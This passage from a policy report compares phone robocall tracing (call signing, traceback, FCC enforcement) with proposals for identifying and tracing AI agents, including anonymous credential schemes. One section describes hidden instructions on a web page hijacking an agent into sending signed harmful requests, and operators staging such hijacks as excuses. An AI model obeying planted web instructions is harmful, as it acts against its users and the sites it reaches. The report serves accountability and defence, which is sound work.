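Some of the coalition's objections are technical. Customers can connect from anywhere and may use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location, so a provider can't reliably report where a caller is. A company that resells another network's service may not control the equipment needed to sign calls. The coalition also warns that only the largest companies could absorb the costs, which would push smaller ones out of the market. Duarte's article, which comes from a law firm allied with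 the coalition's lawyers, gives no cost estimates. Because the coalition lets members participate anonymously, outsiders can't easily check how the rules would affect them.

The National Consumer Law Center would put the strictest checks on internet calling providers. Internet calling lets criminals place many calls at once and falsify their numbers cheaply. The center lists six enforcement cases involving these providers, including one that more than fifty state attorneys general are pursuing together. So the small providers least able to pay for checks operate in the part of the network that scammers use most.

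The coalition and the center both want rules that reflect risk, but the coalition wants them to be voluntary. The center wants providers fined for each illegal call when they deliberately fail to identify the customer. A safe harbour would protect companies from penalties if they complete a prescribed set of steps. The center opposes this because it expects companies to complete the steps and then stop looking for fraud. A safe harbour would at least make compliance costs predictable for a small honest provider.

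Small voice platforms and resellers of model access would face similar costs. Chan and colleagues suggest free, automatic certificates for agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues such certificates to websites. This could make signing cheap, but someone would still have to pay to check identity documents.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

Cryptographers have tried to address the privacy objections with credentials that reveal less than a name. The simplest is a pseudonym, a key that an agent reuses without a name attached. A site can record how the agent behaves and ban its key. However, the site can also link all the agent's visits, and a banned operator can create a new key for free.

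Privacy Pass, an internet standard, prevents the linking. Cloudflare describes how an AI platform could use it to limit each user's requests:

1. The user logs in to the platform, which checks that the user still has some of the hourly allowance.
2. The user's software generates a random number *k* and disguises it, a step called blinding.
3. An issuer signs the disguised number without seeing *k*.
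4. The software removes the disguise and is left with a valid signature on *k*. The number and signature together form a token.
5. The agent gives the token to a website, which checks the signature and confirms that it has never seen *k* before.

The disguise is easiest to follow with RSA, a common signature method. The issuer has a public exponent *e* and a private exponent *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to *d* returns the original number. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number. The software picks a secret random number *r* and sends the issuer *k·rᵉ*. The issuer raises this to the power *d*:

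(k·rᵉ)ᵈ = kᵈ·r

The software divides by *r* to get *kᵈ*, the issuer's signature on *k*. (Real systems scramble and pad *k* first.) The issuer saw only *k·rᵉ*, so it can't recognise the token later, even if it compares records with the website.

If an agent receives 100 of these tokens and then attacks a site, the site can block that request but can't cancel the remaining tokens. A newer design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, replaces the batch with one credential that contains a hidden counter. At each visit, the agent uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the counter is above zero without revealing the count. The site then issues a replacement credential with a lower count, which also stays hidden. The site can stop a misbehaving agent by refusing to issue the replacement.

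Rescorla and Barnes extend this to proof of an attribute. An organisation called an Anchor checks, for example, that a bot's operator is a registered company, and issues a signed endorsement. The bot proves to the website's moderator, which may be the site itself, that it has an endorsement from that Anchor, without revealing which endorsement it has. The proof includes a code tied to the moderator's domain and a period of time. If the bot uses the endorsement twice in that period, the code is the same both times, so the moderator can refuse the second attempt. Another moderator would receive a different code, so the two can't match their records.

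Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) would hide the Anchor as well, since a credential from a particular news site or VPN service reveals something about its holder. The moderator would learn only that one of its trusted Anchors had vouched for the visitor, so it would have to give every newcomer the same initial allowance, set low enough for the least reliable Anchor. An agent could carry its user's credentials, or the agent's operator could act as an Anchor. Both designs are at an early stage, and Rescorla and Barnes warn that theirs has not had significant security analysis.

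Each design still leaves records or secrets with somebody:

| Design | What the website learns | What somebody still has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous key | The same key has returned | The operator holds the private key, and the site holds the key's history |
| Privacy Pass | The token is valid and unused | The platform holds user accounts, the issuer holds a signing key, and the site holds a list of used numbers |
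| Anonymous Credit Tokens | The agent has allowance left | The issuer holds the secret key for credentials, and the site holds a list of used numbers |
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | A particular Anchor approved the operator | The Anchor holds whatever evidence it checked, and the moderator holds the codes |
| Mozilla's PACT | One of several trusted Anchors approved the visitor | Each Anchor holds its own customer records, and the moderator holds the list of Anchors it trusts |

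None of these records connects a harmful request to a name. A court could order an Anchor to hand over its list of approved operators, but neither the Anchor nor the website could tell which operator sent the request. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their system can't support lists of banned bots or audits of a bot's behaviour. They also note that an operator could collect several credentials if registration were cheap. Such credentials can limit an agent that sends a million requests, but they do little against one that needs only a few to publish a defamatory post.

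### Names that only a court can obtain

Tracing requires an organisation that can recover the operator's name, such as the trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues suggest. In one simple version, the agent would attach a new random code to each action, so a website could not connect two visits by the same agent. The intermediary would keep a list linking codes to operators. After a harmful act, the victim would take the code to a court, which could order the intermediary to look up that one entry.

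This version resolves the objection about websites, but the intermediary, or a thief who copied its list, could track every agent on it. Two organisations could share the job, with one linking codes to account numbers and the other linking account numbers to names. A thief, or an employee looking somebody up without permission, would then need both sets of records. This would add another organisation that has to keep records and respond to requests.

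*Visibility into AI Agents* adds that an investigator should show a compelling need, get an independent adjudicator's approval, or both, before seeing identifiable records. Advocacy groups still disagree about how strict this requirement should be for phone calls. The National Consumer Law Center wants phone companies to answer law enforcement requests for a customer's identity within 24 hours unless they have good cause for delay, while CDT and EPIC would allow disclosure only after appropriate legal process. A rule could satisfy both sides by starting the 24 hours when a judge signs the order, but a server rented by the hour might be gone by then.

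## Do signatures say who is really acting?

An investigator with a court order can get the right name only from a company that recorded it, and has to know which company to ask. Signatures are supposed to identify that company. US phone companies have signed calls since 2021, long enough to check how often a signature reaches the recipient and how often the signer was right to vouch for the number.

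Nearly half of calls still arrive without a signature, and the companies most associated with robocalls give most of their calls the highest grade.

### How many calls arrive signed

TNS (2026), which sells call-analysis services to carriers, found that 85% of traffic between the seven largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller carriers.

The gap is real, but the two figures may not cover the same kinds of call. An infographic in an article by TNS (2026) gives 85% as the share for the large carriers' mobile and landline calls alone:

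| Type of call | Largest carriers | Smaller carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile and landline | 85% | 21% |
| Internet calling | 35% | 13% |
| All calls | 79% | 17.5% |

If the infographic is right, the fair comparison is between 79% and 17.5%. The row for internet calling matters most for AI agents, since a voice platform like the one in the granddaughter call would normally reach the phone network over the internet. Even among the largest carriers, about two thirds of internet calls had no valid signature. A later update from TNS (2026) puts the large carriers at about 85% again and the others at around 20% in the first half of 2026.

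TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a victim's phone company receives, because it counts calls as they arrive at hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus software. In August 2026, 54.8% of these calls had a signature, the highest share TransNexus has recorded. That was up from 42.3% in April, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026).

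### How a signature disappears

Many unsigned calls started out signed. The signature travels inside the message that sets up an internet call, and older telephone switches use a different message format. If the granddaughter call passed through one of these switches, this would happen:

1. The originating carrier signs the call and attaches the token to the set-up message.
2. Another company on the route translates the message into the older format. The calling and called numbers have a place in that format, but the token normally doesn't, so the equipment drops it.
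3. Further along, a company with modern equipment translates the message back. It has the two numbers but no token.
4. That company may sign the call again. It knows only who handed it the call, so an honest new signature carries a C and identifies the company that added it.

A single old switch can strip a call's signature, even if the companies at both ends have modern equipment. TNS found that roughly 40% of traffic on routes that bypass the internet this way lacked signatures.

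TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* raises the suspicion that some signers deliberately send calls through older equipment to "launder their identity". The FCC has a similar concern about companies choosing such routes on purpose. Neither gives a count of the calls involved.

Losing the signature doesn't end a trace, but the investigator has to go back to asking one company at a time.

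### What an A is worth

TransUnion, a credit-data company that also sells caller-identification services, told the FCC that 89.4% of calls from the ten providers TransNexus considers the most prolific sources of robocalls carried an A-level attestation.

TransNexus ranks companies by the share of their signed calls that are robocalls, so its top ten can include a tiny company that carries little else and leave out a big one that carries far more robocalls. The share of calls to which the top ten gave an A also varies from month to month. It was 63.8% in April 2026 and 71% in August, but 98.6% in July, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026).

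Nor is 89.4% an error rate. The grade concerns the right to use a number, and a telemarketer who pesters people from its own number qualifies for an A. To find wrong grades, one has to look at calls where the caller had no right to the number. The FCC's notice of May 2026 quotes several estimates from companies and trade groups, and TNS has since added another:

| Calls examined | Grade they carried | Was the grade wrong? |
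|---|---|---|
| Illegal calls in general, from the caller-identity company Numeracle | 48% had an A | Not always, since an illegal call can come from the caller's own number |
| 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, from the American Bankers Association | More than half had an A or B | Yes for an A, but a B makes no claim about the number |
| Calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025, from TNS | About 8% had an A at certain top carriers, and 57% at other carriers | Yes, because nobody could properly call from these numbers |
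| Confirmed spoofed calls in the first half of 2026, from TNS | 17% had an A | Yes |

Invalid numbers, such as those no phone company has assigned, give the cleanest test, but TNS's results for them vary widely. TNS reported that up to 13% of such traffic had an A in 2025, and roughly 1.6% in the first half of 2026. Signers may have improved, or TNS may have changed what it counts. By all the estimates, wrong A grades are common enough for a scammer to obtain one, and smaller carriers have been worse than large ones.

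Even so, the grades are somewhat informative. TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-signed calls as robocalls in August 2026, compared with 3.8% of B-signed calls and 7.8% of C-signed ones. Bercu (2025) told Congress that large-scale spoofing campaigns had declined since signing began. An A is therefore decent evidence about an average call, but poor evidence when the caller set out to get an A.

Wrong grades matter less to an investigator. Lingo gave an A to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls, and the ITG still traced them.

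### Why signers get the grade wrong

The technical standard lets each phone company decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number. Lingo had relied on its customer's general promise to use only numbers it was entitled to.

An honest company may also lack the facts. A customer can rent a number from one phone company and place calls through another, which has no record of who holds the number. Or a carrier may sell service through a chain of resellers and know only its direct customer, not the caller. The FCC calls this a knowledge gap and believes bad actors exploit it to hide from the company that signs their calls.

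Carriers also have a financial incentive to grade calls too high. Numeracle points out that they earn more when they carry more calls, whatever the calls are for. The FCC worries that some companies sell better grades, or lower a customer's grade as a punishment, though it asks for evidence of this and reports no cases. A grade can also be dishonestly low. ZipDX, a conferencing company that studies robocalls, has given the FCC evidence that some companies may choose low grades so that a call attracts less scrutiny.

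The FCC's notice is inconsistent about the main cause. In one paragraph the FCC blames vague rules on what a signer must check, and in the next it blames bad actors. Clearer rules would help a confused carrier but would do little to deter a company that knowingly takes money from scammers, which has to be deterred by the threat of losing its certificate.

So far, a phone company that signs calls with the wrong grade has run little risk of permanently losing its credentials. STI-GA told FCC staff that, apart from the revocations over fees and revenue data, it had never permanently removed a company on its own initiative. It had approached some companies after complaints about wrong grades, and they either fixed the problem before losing their credentials or got them back afterwards. According to STI-GA, the smallest signers pay only $450 a year towards the system, so the fee won't keep out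 a scammer's phone company.

### When the signer is not where the call began

The Industry Traceback Group can also use traces to compare the company named in the signature with the company it finds at the start of the route. In 2024 the signer was somewhere on the route in 70% of traces and was the originating provider in only 55%. In 336 traces of A-graded calls, the signer and the originating provider were different companies. Nine companies signed A-graded calls without appearing on the route.

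Many of the 336 may have an innocent explanation, since carriers could still use another company's certificate in 2024. But an investigator who went straight to the signer would have reached the wrong company.

TransNexus summarises what the group told FCC staff about 2025. The originating provider had signed the call in 65% of traces, up ten percentage points if the two years' figures measure the same thing. The group also found:

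- About 1,000 traces in which a company further down the route had given the call an A or B. Only the company that puts a call on the network is supposed to give those grades. Some phone companies were still switching to their own certificates that year, which may account for part of the total.
- About 75 traces of calls with a spoofed number and an A.
- About 45 traces of spoofed calls with an A that came from a hacked calling platform.
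- A small number of companies that signed with a revoked certificate. Revocation works only if the company receiving the call checks whether the certificate is still valid.
- Some signers that did not appear on the route. They could be outside signing services, or companies lending a certificate to somebody who should not have one.

TransNexus gives rounded counts and no total for the year, so these figures are less firm than the group's own for 2024.

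These counts cannot be used to estimate how common the faults are in ordinary calls, because the group traces calls that somebody already suspects, excludes lawful traffic, and relies on outside companies for examples. A new campaign or a change of priorities can also alter the mix of calls traced. The traces do show that each fault occurs, and the larger counts show that investigators routinely find calls signed by the wrong company.

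### A correct signature on a SIM box

A SIM box is a device that holds many SIM cards. Calls reach it over the internet, often from another country, and it sends each one out through a SIM card as an ordinary mobile call. The mobile carrier recognises the card as its own and knows the number belongs to that card, so it gives the call an A.

That A may be correct. The card is authorized to use the number, and no company on the route has lied or skipped a check. But the signature identifies the card's carrier, and the person who sent the call to the box may be thousands of miles away, with a different phone company or none. More accurate grading can't fix this, since the problem arises even when the grade is correct.

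The ITG traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes in 2024. They included scams that impersonated banks, cable companies and delivery firms, and some that targeted Mandarin speakers. The group was looking for SIM boxes, so its count is poor evidence of how common they are. TNS estimates that more than 15% of the calls it tagged as spam had links to SIM farms, which are large collections of these devices. SIM boxes may also explain some of the decline in traces that end abroad, since they make foreign calls look domestic.

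Investigators have one advantage with a SIM box, because it has to sit somewhere and connect to nearby phone masts. The ITG shares data among its members partly so that police can find the location. In September 2025 the US Secret Service reported that it had dismantled a large SIM farm network. The person looking after the equipment may know little about the callers, but a raid can produce computers, payment records and a suspect to question.

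Somebody must also buy all those SIM cards, so the National Consumer Law Center's plan to check bulk buyers of prepaid service, but not individuals, would be useful here.

### What the proposed rules would mend

Under the FCC's proposals of May 2026, a carrier could give an A if it had itself assigned the number to the customer. If another company had assigned the number, the customer might present a delegate certificate, which is signed proof from that company that the customer may use the number. A general promise like the one Lingo accepted would no longer be enough.

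The main proposals address different faults:

| Fault | Proposed remedy | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers accept a customer's word about a number | Require proof that the customer may use it | Callers who rent a number properly and then lie on the phone |
| Resellers stand between the carrier and the caller | Make the company that serves the caller choose the grade | Resellers that are themselves dishonest |
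| Signers choose a wrong grade for gain | Ban wilful misgrading, and grades that depend on payment | The need to detect it and prove intent |
| Offenders keep their right to sign | Vet signers first, give STI-GA data from traces and call analysis, and remove violators permanently | Offenders who return behind a new company |
| Calls arrive unsigned | Forbid companies to accept unsigned internet calls | Original signatures lost on older equipment |
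| Scammers use SIM boxes or hacked platforms | No direct remedy in the grading rules | Most of the problem |

The FCC also asks whether ten business days would be enough for STI-GA to review evidence against a signer, and whether STI-GA should suspend the worst offenders immediately. A company can place millions of calls in a single day, so ten days is a long time for a review.

The plan also covers the certification authorities that issue signing certificates. FCC staff have heard anecdotal evidence that some of these authorities supply a disproportionate share of the certificates used to sign wrong grades. The FCC does not know of any authority that STI-GA has ever suspended or removed.

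The FCC does not appear to have adopted these proposals by early December 2026. Its most recent robocall rules deal with access to phone numbers. *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026) reports that the FCC voted to deny China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom direct access. *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* (Telecompaper) reports that internet calling companies will also need new national security certifications before they can get numbers directly. These rules may keep some numbers away from scammers, but they don't change what a carrier must check before it signs a call.

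Even under the May proposals, the granddaughter call could still be correctly graded A. Requiring the voice platform to choose the grade would bring the signature one step closer to the operator, but only if the platform counts as a phone company.

### What would happen to signed agents

Signed agent traffic is too new to have a record like this, so any lesson from the phone system is a prediction. Agents can already avoid signatures more easily than phone callers can. A phone carrier signs a call whether or not the caller wants it to, so coverage could approach 100% without scammers' cooperation. Under Web Bot Auth, the sender's side makes the signature, and because people's browsers generally don't sign requests, a harmful agent can leave the signature off and try to pass as a person.

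A phone company may one day refuse all unsigned internet calls, but a website that refused all unsigned requests would lose most of its human visitors. It could instead require signatures only for risky actions, such as opening an account or publishing a post, and ask people without signatures to verify themselves some other way.

#### A paid signer that does not check

Suppose a company hosts agents for a monthly fee, accepts anyone with a working payment card, and signs every customer's requests with the same key. Web Bot Auth has no equivalent of the A grade, so the company makes no false claim when it signs a scammer's requests. A website would be wrong to treat the company's good reputation as a guarantee of each customer.

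Schemes that certify an agent's operator or safety would bring back the grading problem, because the issuer would often earn its fee from the party it was checking. Carriers have the same conflict when they earn money from the callers they grade. As with TRUSTe, somebody would have to check the issuers and be willing to expel them.

Websites could track which signers send abusive traffic. This might work well if abuse is concentrated, as it is on the phone network, where ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. But identifying those carriers hasn't been enough to remove them. Websites would also find it hard to block bad signers, because a small one can buy a new domain and blocking a large one would shut out thousands of honest customers.

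The *origid* code in the phone token suggests a remedy for large signers. The minimum Web Bot Auth signature doesn't include a similar reference code for each customer, but an agent host could add one. A website could then report or block one customer without affecting the others. To prevent tracking across sites, the host would have to give each customer a different code at each site.

#### A hijacked agent

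When criminals hack a calling platform, the signature leads to the platform's owner, who is also a victim. An agent's signature can likewise lead to a victim if somebody steals a key or an account. Hidden instructions on a web page can cause the same problem without any theft. The agent's software signs the resulting requests as usual, and they pass every check because the right agent did send them.

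InterSAGE's separate storage for keys would not stop this, though its limits on permissions would contain the damage.

The signature would still help an investigator, because it identifies the agent whose logs may contain the hostile page, and that page may lead to the attacker. This requires the operator to record what the agent read as well as what it did.

Operators will also falsely claim that their agents were hijacked. In about 7% of completed phone traces in 2024, providers reported that somebody had compromised their customer's system or account. Some of those reports were probably true, but others may have been excuses. An agent's operator could even plant the hidden instructions on their own web page so that the logs would match the story. Investigators would then need to find out who controlled the page and how the agent came to visit it.

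#### A valid key with an unknown holder

An agent that signs with its operator's own key closely resembles the SIM box. The operator registers a domain under a false name, publishes a key there and signs every request correctly. A website's owner can't tell from the signatures who holds the key, no matter how long the site has been receiving them.

Finding the key's holder could be harder than finding a SIM box, because a key has no location and its owner can copy it to a server in any country. The investigator would have to ask the domain registrar and the host for payment records, or the website for the network addresses that sent the requests.

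An operator could also sell or rent out a key with a good reputation, and the signature would not show that someone else was using it. Short-lived keys would not prevent this if the seller kept control of the domain and published a new key for each buyer. A site that relies on a key's history should therefore limit what even a trusted key can do at once.

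## Does the trail survive intermediaries that will not help?

Investigators can trace a call whose signature is missing or misleading, as long as each company on the route names the company that handed it the call. In August 2026 the FCC described a set of scam calls for which a company near the start of the route did not respond.

### The calls that came through RGTN

On 1 May 2026, three employees of Blue-Grace Logistics received calls on their personal mobile phones. The caller claimed to work in the company's IT department and asked them to find and forward internal emails. The caller ID showed Blue-Grace's own toll-free number, but the number's carrier confirmed that the calls had not come from its network.

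Blue-Grace complained to the FCC, which had the ITG trace all three calls. The FCC reported the result in its *Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic* (2026), a letter of 24 August to RGTN USA, a phone company with a New York address. RGTN was the gateway provider, the US company that took the calls from abroad. It had received them from TheSwissXperts, a provider with a Swiss address, which had received them from GUGUcompany. The ITG wrote to GUGUcompany and got no reply, so all three traces ended there and the FCC names no caller.

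RGTN had also carried other suspicious calls from TheSwissXperts:

- **Calls posing as police.** In April a caller used the number and name of the police department in Hawley, Texas. In January another used a number belonging to US Customs and Border Protection in Virginia.
- **False emergencies.** Two local police departments and the FBI asked for traces of three calls that reported dangers such as bombs or shootings. One, on 19 April, displayed the number of a science museum in Wall, New Jersey, and led to the evacuation of about 500 people from a conference there. Police searched the buildings with explosives dogs and found that the report was a hoax.
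- **Robocalls.** Between January and May, recorded or artificial voices claimed to be from Coinbase, Amazon or Walmart. One told people they had been charged $1,279.99 and should press a key to cancel. These calls reached honeypot lines that belonged to no customer, so nobody could have consented to them.

The FCC doesn't say whether GUGUcompany was also behind these calls or whether an AI agent placed any of them. An agent could have asked for the emails and used the same route.

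The FCC gave RGTN 48 hours to take effective steps against illegal traffic, and 14 days to investigate the calls, block similar ones and report back. The FCC had alleged violations at this stage but had not made a finding. If RGTN failed to comply, the FCC could eventually order every phone company directly downstream to refuse all of its calls.

The traces didn't reach the caller, but they identified an American company that the FCC could threaten with disconnection. RGTN could stop accepting calls from TheSwissXperts, or TheSwissXperts could drop GUGUcompany, without anyone learning who had phoned Blue-Grace. That might protect the next victim, but police need a name to charge somebody over the evacuation in New Jersey. The process was also slow: the letter went out 115 days after the calls to Blue-Grace.

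### Silent, fake and short-lived companies

Many phone companies ignored the ITG before GUGUcompany did. The Industry Traceback Group's *Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts of Suspected Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) counts 77 that left three or more requests unanswered in 2024, down from 94 in 2023. The 77 were about 11% of the 714 companies that appeared in traces in 2024. The share of requests that failed could be different, because a large carrier may answer hundreds of requests while a small one ignores three.

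Other companies answer but say they can't find the call in their records. The ITG saw more of these replies in 2024 and calls them an emerging tactic. Some may be honest, since a company can lose records or search for the wrong time, but the effect on the trace is the same.

Some fraudsters register a web domain that resembles a real phone company's, pose as that company and persuade another carrier to accept their calls. When the ITG later asks that carrier where a call came from, it names the real company, which never handled the call. The ITG found such impostors especially often behind calls that impersonated government agencies, utilities and banks.

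The ITG now holds a carrier responsible if the carrier names an impostor or a company that won't cooperate. This seems fair, because the carrier agreed to do business with that company and should have a contract and payment records. A tracing body for AI agents could adopt the same rule. If a reseller of model access refused to identify a customer, the reseller's vendor would have to explain why it still supplied the reseller.

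Companies new to the ITG also keep appearing, recently at 30 or more a month. Many are probably ordinary small firms with one bad customer. But Rupy reports that some filings in the Robocall Mitigation Database used stolen identities, so some of the new companies may be recent fabrications.

### What a few refusals do to a trace

Suppose each company on a route answers with probability *p*, whatever the others do. A trace with *n* hops then finishes with probability *pⁿ*. The average trace in 2024 had 4.9 hops, which gives:

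0.95^4.9 ≈ 0.78

0.90^4.9 ≈ 0.60

So if companies answer 95% of requests, about 78% of traces finish, and if they answer 90%, only about 60% do. Longer routes do worse:

| Chance that each company answers | 3 hops | 4.9 hops | 7 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| 95% | 86% | 78% | 70% |
| 90% | 73% | 60% | 48% |

These are illustrations, not the ITG's actual completion rates. The least realistic assumption is that every company is equally likely to answer. The victim's phone company has little reason to refuse, while the caller can choose a company at the other end that will. If the last company answers only half the time and all the others answer 99% of the time, the result is:

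0.99^3.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.48

Even if all the other companies cooperated perfectly, this figure would rise only to 0.50, so stricter deadlines for honest carriers would do little for the traces that matter most.

Tracing several calls from one campaign may not help either. All three of Blue-Grace's traces failed because the calls had come through the same company, which did not answer. If each trace had an independent 40% chance of failing, all three would fail only about 6% of the time (0.4³ = 0.064). More traces help if an operator uses several routes and one of them goes through companies that answer.

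### SK Teleco's unanswered requests

A company can also cooperate for a while and then stop. SK Teleco, a phone company with an address in Missoula, Montana, originated calls that played a recording of "Mary" or "Kimberly" from Walmart announcing a $919.45 order for a PlayStation 5. People who pressed 1 to cancel reached live operators, some of whom pretended to work for a federal agency and asked for personal details such as Social Security numbers.

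The FCC's *Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic* (2025) gives YouMail's estimate that the campaign placed nearly 8 million calls between January and April 2025. YouMail's data also showed that SK Teleco had signed over 97% of the campaign's identified calls between May 2024 and March 2025, so in this case the signatures clearly pointed to one company.

The FCC's notice and the FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026) give this sequence:

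| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January to 3 February 2025 | SK Teleco originates 13 calls that the ITG later traces. It names two customers as the source |
| 27 March 2025 | A new company, Mexico IP Phone, begins carrying the same campaign |
| 31 March to 11 April 2025 | SK Teleco ignores trace requests for 16 more calls |
| 2 December 2025 | The FCC sends SK Teleco a notice |
| 3 and 10 December 2025 | SK Teleco replies that a spam filter had caught the requests |
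| 20 April 2026 | The FCC issues an initial order, and SK Teleco signs for it but doesn't reply |
| 12 June 2026 | The FCC removes SK Teleco from the database and orders other companies to block it |

The spam filter could explain why SK Teleco missed the requests in April 2025, but not why the company told the FCC in December that it had completed its answers or was completing them. The ITG confirmed the following March that it had received no answers.

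SK Teleco also told the FCC that it had blocked the Walmart calls and cut off the customers in April 2025. By then the campaign had begun moving to Mexico IP Phone, which became its main signer in April and May. The two companies shared a switching system, website provider, domain registrar, email provider and registered agent (the person or firm that accepts legal papers for a company). The FCC concluded that they appeared to be closely affiliated.

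The FCC's final order came 14 months after the last unanswered request. Nearly eight of those months passed before the FCC sent its first notice, so a shorter deadline for SK Teleco's reply would not have removed most of the delay. The order may stop SK Teleco from returning under its own name, but it came too late to stop the campaign at its source.

### Why other phone companies kept taking the calls

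SK Teleco could reach victims only because other phone companies accepted its calls. In comments that the FCC quotes, the National Consumer Law Center argues that these companies had learned of SK Teleco's role from repeated traces and still let the calls through.

Part of the reason intermediaries don't help is financial. A carrier that turns away a bad customer loses the income, and a competitor may carry the same calls anyway. The people harmed are usually other companies' customers.

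The present know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) rule is also loose. Phone companies must take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the companies that hand them calls aren't using them to carry a high volume of illegal traffic. The rule doesn't define a high volume or list the steps.

Even a conscientious carrier may find it hard to decide whether to disconnect an upstream company. The company can mix scam calls with lawful ones, or send scam calls in short bursts, so disconnecting it would also cut off innocent callers. The carrier also may not know about traces that reached the same company through another carrier. The FCC has asked the industry how easily carriers can obtain another company's trace history.

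Warnings alone have had mixed results at best. In August 2025, the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force, a group of state attorneys general, sent notices to 37 phone companies about suspicious traffic and told the companies directly downstream that they were carrying it. Its *List of Downstreams Providers Carrying Noticed Target Call Traffic* (2025) includes Belthrough. The FCC sent Belthrough its own notice the next month. Belthrough kept transmitting suspected illegal robocalls, and by March 2026 the FCC had ordered other companies to block it, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026).

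Somos' *FCC's Latest Robocall Crackdown* reports that another company, Ananya Traders, was linked to 298 traces in the year to May 2025, or nearly six a week. The company was still in the database that September, when the FCC gave it 14 days to file a proper plan for preventing robocalls.

A small number of companies seem to be behind most illegal calls. In ZipDX's analysis, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls and 45 accounted for 90%. Twenty-five carriers is equivalent to about 0.2% of the 10,872 phone companies in the database in April 2026. ZipDX's sample may not represent all illegal calls, but if the result is even roughly right, carriers could block most of them by refusing calls from a short list of companies.

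The list is hard to keep up to date. ACA International, a trade association, told the FCC that companies often reappear under new names after being punished, and the ITG has found groups of providers that seem to be the same business. The FCC can remove companies in bulk, as it did with more than 1,200 on 25 August 2025, according to *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley. That number is a poor measure of how many scam calls stopped, since some of the companies may have carried hardly any.

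### The proposed checks on upstream companies

In May 2026 the FCC proposed replacing the loose KYUP duty with specific steps. Before accepting calls from a new upstream company, and again when renewing a contract or receiving worrying information, a phone company would have to:

1. **Collect information**, including the company's real place of business, its bank, and the names of everyone who owns at least 10% of it. Its leaders and ultimate owners would have to supply copies of government ID.
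2. **Review its record**, including its filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database, its right to sign calls, and any FCC action against it.
3. **Verify the answers**, for example by speaking to an owner or manager, looking for fake staff photographs on its website, and comparing its details with those of other upstream companies.
4. **Monitor its calls** and follow up new evidence.
5. **Refuse or end service** if the evidence gives an objectively reasonable basis for thinking that the company is not genuine or is likely to transmit illegal calls.

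The FCC would also remove the words "high volume", so the duty would cover all illegal calls. Phone companies would keep the information for at least four years, and a safe harbour would protect reasonable decisions to disconnect someone.

The comparison in the third step is the most promising answer to the SK Teleco problem. A carrier might have noticed that Mexico IP Phone used the same registered agent and email provider as SK Teleco, but only if it had dealt with SK Teleco before. The FCC suggests that outside firms could do these checks for many carriers and combine what they find.

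The checks would reach GUGUcompany only indirectly. RGTN would have to investigate TheSwissXperts, and disconnect it if RGTN learned that TheSwissXperts had no way to keep its own upstream companies within the law. But RGTN would not have to collect GUGUcompany's bank details or speak to its owner. A fraudster could therefore avoid a direct check by adding another company to the route.

Delays could also weaken the rules. The FCC asks whether carriers should have up to 30 days to evaluate evidence and act, and proposes five business days' notice before disconnection. The Walmart campaign averaged about 2 million calls a month in early 2025, so a carrier handling all of them could let through about 2 million more if it took the full 30 days. ZipDX has suggested 72 hours when an upstream company can't resolve a problem.

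### The objections, and whether the rules are in force

Some of the strongest objections are to the part of the plan that would give similar work to STI-GA, the industry body that governs who may sign calls. In August 2026, STI-GA filed *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority*, which oppose requiring it to vet applicants this way or reject those it considers "unlikely to comply".

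STI-GA's board is made up of representatives from phone, cable and internet companies, including AT&T, Comcast and Google, with seats for small cable, landline and wireless companies. Asking them to predict which applicants will misbehave would let companies exclude competitors, and STI-GA warns that they could face antitrust claims. It would rather enforce objective rules and leave judgements about illegal calls to the FCC and law enforcement.

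STI-GA also disputes the FCC's report that STI-GA had never permanently removed a signer on its own initiative, except over fees and revenue data. STI-GA describes eight investigations that began with state attorneys general. It says it permanently removed one company, suspended another and permanently removed it after the FCC acted, and worked with the other six to correct their signing. If this is right, the threat of expulsion is more real than the FCC suggested, though eight cases are few compared with the ITG's figures.

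The comments also expose a weakness in the arrangement. STI-GA relies on an applicant's filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database, and carriers would check both that filing and the applicant's right to sign. But the FCC accepts every filing and looks for false ones afterwards, so a fraudster who files falsely has already passed part of every later check. In July 2026 the FCC proposed reforms to the database, which Rupy told Congress include vetting companies before admitting them. That might do more good than asking thousands of carriers to repeat the same check.

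Rupy objects more generally to fixed checklists, because fraudsters change routes as soon as one closes. He wants legitimate companies to be free to adapt. But they already have that freedom under the existing KYUP duty, and SK Teleco's calls still got through. The FCC would also let carriers go beyond the minimum steps, but it lacks evidence that those steps would catch companies with well-prepared paperwork.

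Smaller carriers have objected most clearly to a separate FCC plan that would allow phone numbers to be resold only once. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association whose members include many of these carriers, opposes the plan because small internet calling companies often can't afford to obtain numbers directly in every area and buy them through wholesalers instead. INCOMPAS supports making resellers certify that they won't knowingly assist illegal robocalls. In June it was still studying the KYUP proposals.

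The resale plan would shorten the trail from a phone number to its user, which may otherwise run through several resellers. The hop calculation applies to resellers too. If each company responds 90% of the time, cutting the chain from five companies to two would raise an investigator's chance of reaching the end from 59% to 81%. INCOMPAS would reply that the plan would hurt many honest companies and their customers, and that criminals can spoof a number without buying it.

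The KYUP rules were still only proposals in August 2026, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted them by early December. Even if the FCC adopted them now, they would take effect at least 12 months after publication. Carriers would then have up to six more months to check the companies they already deal with, so some of those companies might go unchecked until mid-2028.

### The networks behind abusive hosts
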